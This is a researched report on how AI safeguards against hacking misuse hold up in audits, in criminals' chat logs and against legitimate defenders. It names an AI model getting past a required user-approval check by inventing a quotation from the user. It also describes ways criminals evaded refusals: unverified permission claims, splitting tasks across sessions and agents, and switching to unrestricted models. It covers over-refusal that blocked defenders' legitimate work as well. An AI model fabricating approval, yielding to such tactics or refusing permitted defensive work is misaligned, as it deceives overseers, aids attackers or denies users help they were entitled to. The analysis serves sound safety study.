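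Claims of permission are a more specific problem for hacking requests. In an automated audit, investigator models played users and simulated situations in about 4,100 sessions with each Claude model, and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable authorisation for harmful actions more readily than Opus 5, and about as readily as Mythos 5. Anthropic calls this worrying. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since the scenarios are not a sample of real use, and Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the investigators.

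Models should be somewhat willing to believe users, since earlier models were less likely to help student defenders who truthfully said they had permission. But the audit counted cases in which a user's claim led the model to help with a request it would otherwise have refused, which is what a lying attacker wants.

During Anthropic's internal use, the same model sometimes claimed more permission than it had. In one case, a check required the user's approval, and the model got past it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. Monitoring found this and similar ways around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs.

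In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, a simulated user follows a plan to steer the conversation towards harm, and the model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Mythos 5.1's scores were broadly similar to those of Mythos 5, but lower for surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a test about elections, the user kept reframing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how someone could make such a list.

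These patterns were not widespread, and the examples do not concern hacking, but they show that a model can give way gradually without ever withdrawing its refusal. Anthropic says it needs to improve the ability to sustain a judgement over a long conversation.

The filters can also replace a refusal with an answer. When Anthropic repeated part of the audit with its fallbacks switched on, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone. The filters had sent some requests to older models, which answered them although Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The older models may be less useful to an attacker, so their answers do not necessarily increase the danger. But a user who wants any answer at all may do better by triggering the filter.

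### The November 2026 pause

Anthropic continued to release more capable models after Fable 5.1. On 9 November it launched Fable 5.2 for all users, with what it described as strong cybersecurity safeguards, and offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations that applied through its recently expanded verification programmes.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until its misuse filters improved. A pause on general release does not necessarily rule out a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview.

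Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had made a separate decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September that called for slower AI development.

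The release pause is stronger evidence of what Anthropic thinks of its filters than a favourable system card score, because the pause costs the company sales. It suggests that Anthropic does not trust its present filters to protect a more capable model from misuse. The company did not withdraw Fable 5.2, so it presumably considers the filters adequate for that model. Anthropic may also have had political reasons for the pause, since the essay proposes principles for AI legislation and presents the company's voluntary measures as steps towards them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the training delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

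## What records of real use show

Records of real use contain what criminals and defenders actually asked for, whereas every test relies on attacks that somebody invented. However, the records cover only people whose conversations somebody later found.

The most detailed records of criminals using AI come from Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. For Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, researchers read logs from criminals' machines. The criminals had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

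Some of the users wrote malicious programs and others ran fraud or spam campaigns. A third group looked for security weaknesses, and at least some of them seem to have been legitimate researchers.

### How often safeguards engaged

Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection and that most of these users got models to comply without any sophisticated technique. Users often met little resistance when they made unverified claims to own the target or have permission, or when they spread work over separate sessions. But the study doesn't support "most" with figures, since it gives neither the number of users nor the share of requests that a safeguard stopped. It also doesn't separate models' own refusals from blocks by the provider.

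The eleven published cases, counting each group of similar users as one, give a rough idea of what happens in real use. In one case no conversation survives, and in another the surviving conversations don't connect the model to the crime. In five of the other nine, a model objected at some point.

| What the user wanted | How the model responded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A program to flood targets with traffic | Built it, then objected as the purpose became clearer | The user kept arguing and the model kept objecting |
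| A platform for sending bulk email to old addresses | Objected, then withdrew the objection after one unverified claim | The model built the platform and helped run it |
| Weaknesses in apps that handle cryptocurrency | Refused | The user switched to an unrestricted model, which complied |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses to companies | Often asked for proof of permission | Repeating the claim was sometimes enough |
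| Tests of Brazilian shopping and health-care sites | Refused some requests but accepted bare claims of ownership for others | The model ran more than 500 commands |

As far as the logs show, no refusal ended a whole project, but some refusals of particular requests held. In the Brazilian case, the model refused to run an exploit against a working website without written authorisation, or to make a page for stealing passwords, and the study does not report that the user later got either. But the same logs record password attacks on a shared server after the user acknowledged that it did not belong to the target.

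In the bulk-mail case, an unverified claim was enough to reverse the model's objection. The model first called the plan close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. The operator then claimed that they were former users of the site. The model accepted this and invented its own explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies. Although this case involved spam, the same mistake of treating a claim as a fact matters for hacking requests.

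Refusing to help with hacking is sometimes a mistake. One of the four users who met no reported objection from the model was apparently a legitimate researcher working for a company that pays for reports of security weaknesses. The researcher's instruction file listed which systems were in and out of scope, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings.

### Split tasks and what the model can see

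Splitting a task within one conversation made most models in 3R-Bench less likely to comply fully, but splitting work over several sessions and files helped users in the Talos logs get past safeguards. These results are compatible because the models in 3R-Bench had every earlier step in context when they answered the last request. Unless memory or files bring back the rest, a model in a new session has only the current fragment, which may look harmless.

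The most extreme example of this was Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit that divided its campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, none of which had the full objective. The researchers found little or no sign that any model objected. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

The novice who wanted to flood targets with traffic said the program was for testing home defences, and the model built it. Later in the same long exchange, the user mentioned Android televisions and seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model objected more strongly as the evidence accumulated. This resembles what happened in 3R-Bench, except that here the model had already supplied the basic program.

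However, seeing the whole task did not always lead the model to refuse. A Chinese-speaking user told the model that attacks on live camera services were part of a hacking competition. Over two sessions, the model took more than 4,200 actions and found recordings that the user could watch without an account. The study mentions no refusal. An attempt to take over the server failed for technical reasons.

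OpenAI now links a user's conversations to some extent, which should help against hacking work split across sessions on its own service. Linking cannot help when the user does other parts of the work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, in which case no single company has all the conversations.

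### Skill as a limit

Cisco Talos found that users' skill largely determined what they could build. Novices made programs that technically worked but could not improve them, while experts built powerful attack platforms and automated the search for unknown flaws. The novice with the televisions had to keep going back to the model for repairs, and each request gave the model another chance to refuse. An expert could have finished the work without the model. Refusals therefore probably hinder novices more than experts, even though experts can do more damage.

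Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, seems to say that sophisticated attacks no longer need skilled attackers. Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist who, apparently alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. Its example of a Chinese-speaking espionage group is less convincing, because although two members were undergraduates, one of them had worked at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

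Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill was part of the score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so it accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

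The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cisco Talos judged the quality of what people built, while Guru and colleagues measured how worrying the misuse was. A crude program can still do harm. In one Talos case, a novice-to-intermediate programmer used AI to turn public research into a tool that collected passwords and other secrets from 54 systems. A lack of skill may therefore make an attack cruder without stopping it from working on a poorly protected target.

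### Switching to unrestricted models

The user who wanted weaknesses in cryptocurrency apps spent a long time trying to persuade the first model, which kept refusing. This only delayed the attack, because the user then switched to an unrestricted model. That model worked quickly and, in at least one case, copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

Criminals also sell such models. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that costs between $22 and $75 a month and that its seller advertises as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos asked it for a simple program for controlling someone else's computer and received source code, which Sophos did not run. Sophos could not verify the seller's claim that the service uses its own large model. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that the service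 is built on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba.

People would be unlikely to pay for Luciferus if jailbreaks of the leading models were free, easy and lasting, so the market for it is some evidence that refusals and patches inconvenience criminals. However, nobody has published how many customers it has. Other products of this kind depend on the models they claim to replace. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, the criminal service Xanthorox claimed to be a private, custom-built AI but actually ran on a mix of commercial and open-source tools. Google disabled accounts linked to the abuse.

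If an attacker is willing to switch models, the effect of a refusal depends on how much worse the other model is. The refusal delays the attack by a few hours if the other model can do the same job, but it may prevent the attack if only the refusing model can find a particular flaw.

### Bans after the event

The developers' own threat reports mostly describe a different kind of enforcement, finding attackers and closing their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its hacking cases include Russian espionage against Ukraine, data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, and the hacktivist's campaign. The accounts of these cases describe at length what Claude did but mention no refusals. Anthropic stresses that it chose the cases because they were notable,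 so they are not typical of misuse.

Anthropic finds such users through automated detection, its enforcement staff, tips from partners and public information, according to *Threat Intelligence*, its page about the team that does this work. Investigators then work out what the user was doing, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards.

Misuse can go far before an account is banned. Among the 832 banned accounts, the median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques, and 560 accounts (67%) had used it to develop malware. Anthropic scored about a third of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year, and 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In response, Anthropic extended its classifiers and activation probes to cover the techniques that the most dangerous users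 favoured.

A ban may come too late to help the current victim, though it protects future ones. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only a refusal or an immediate block can help against an attack that fast.

Bans also work badly when the attacker uses somebody else's account. Programs connect to Claude with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. When an attacker uses a stolen key, their requests are mixed with the customer's and billed to the customer. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and the hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. These cases suggest that a capable criminal can replace a banned account quite easily.

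Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strictest cyber filters. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two months of the period and Mythos was never on general sale. The finding also doesn't rule out misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

In October 2025, OpenAI described accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, that had tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware. IT Brew (2025) reported that the models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the users then asked for help with the code in stages after the models blocked their direct requests. They still got material they could work with this way, until OpenAI banned them.

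In May 2026 Google said that it limits misuse of Gemini with the same combination of classifiers, protections in the model itself and the disabling of malicious accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini, so its researchers can also discover misuse without access to the attacker's chats. That month Google also reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

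### The people missing from the records

Much of this evidence depends on chance discoveries. In November 2026, Google's researchers reported finding an exposed server with an AI system that studied software updates and attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims. If the operator had secured it, the case might never have become public. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

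Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves much less evidence than someone who carries on for months. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to help with a break-in. It refuses 900, who give up, and helps the other 100. If researchers later find the logs of one in ten of those who got help, but only one in a hundred of those who gave up, they will have ten cases where the model helped and nine where it refused. The safeguards will seem to have failed about half the time, although they failed only a tenth of the time.

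Anthropic's 832 accounts have a similar bias. Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail about what the users had done. A user who left after Claude refused their first message would rarely qualify.

Other gaps make misuse look rarer than it is. Careful criminals do not leave logs on open servers. A developer cannot count misuse it has not detected, or see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Logs also omit people who never asked because they expected a refusal. Researchers can therefore use these records to prove that safeguards fail in real crimes, and to learn how, but not to calculate a failure rate.

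### Refusals of legitimate defenders

Campbell and colleagues studied a better sample of defenders' prompts. All 2,390 came from a competition and were legitimate, so every refusal was a false refusal. The models refused 291 (12.2%). The researchers detected refusals by searching the replies for typical phrases, and they counted deflections and vague advice as refusals. Some of these replies would count as bounded assistance under the definitions used here, so the rate of outright refusals was lower.

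The refusal rate varied with the model and the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and a version of Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
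| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as prompts without them (30.5% versus 11.2%). Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. But they sorted real prompts by keyword instead of writing matched pairs, and students may have used these words mainly for riskier tasks.

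The words also explain few of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained them, and that these prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. The other 255 or so refusals were of prompts without the words. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from the keywords and any mention of permission, they scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.83 when they used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning. The models evidently reacted to the general resemblance between defence and attack, which a defender can't remove by avoiding a few words.

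The models refused students' prompts that mentioned authorisation nearly twice as often as their other prompts, and removing the mention lowered the refusal rate. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that had both a security keyword and a statement of permission. That figure is uncertain because the other rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

Honest students in the competition got help less often when they mentioned permission, while criminals in the Talos logs did well by claiming it. These findings are compatible, because 78% of the competition prompts that mentioned permission still got help. A claim can make a model more likely to refuse and still succeed most of the time, particularly for someone who can repeat it. The criminals also used newer tools, and the logs over-represent users whose claims worked. Neither set of records suggests that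 models can tell a true claim from a false one.

### The same request on different days

Professionals complain that they cannot predict what a model will do. The same request may get a detailed answer one day, a shortened safe version the next and a refusal on another, according to *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. People in the industry said this happened even to users AI companies had vetted for trusted access. An employee of a smartphone component maker without such access said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task.

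These are complaints from a few people, with no count of how often the answers differed. They are plausible, though, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If it fully answers a request 80% of the time, two separate tries will have different outcomes in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases. Companies also adjust their filters, and earlier messages or stored memories can change the answer. A user who sees only the reply cannot tell which of these caused the difference.

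Unpredictable refusals hurt honest users more than they hurt attackers. An attacker who is refused can keep trying. A professional has to plan work around the tool, and may have to prove to a client that a weakness is real. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, points out that it is hard to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some researchers don't mind the filters, since they use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and leave finding the weakness to a person.

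Some defenders, like the criminals, respond to refusals by switching models. Chris Thompson, head of the company RemoteThreat, says the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models. People also switch for other reasons. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, says his colleagues prefer local models for finding flaws and developing exploits because the material then stays on their own systems.

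In July 2026 a refusal also slowed the response to a real break-in. After OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate. It refused, and they lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece that describes the episode, points out that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

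The piece also argues that attackers face no such penalty. That seems too strong, because in Cisco Talos' own logs one user argued with a model at length over repairs and another gave up on a model altogether. Still, attackers can choose when to act and wait for a better answer, which defenders can't do in the middle of a break-in.
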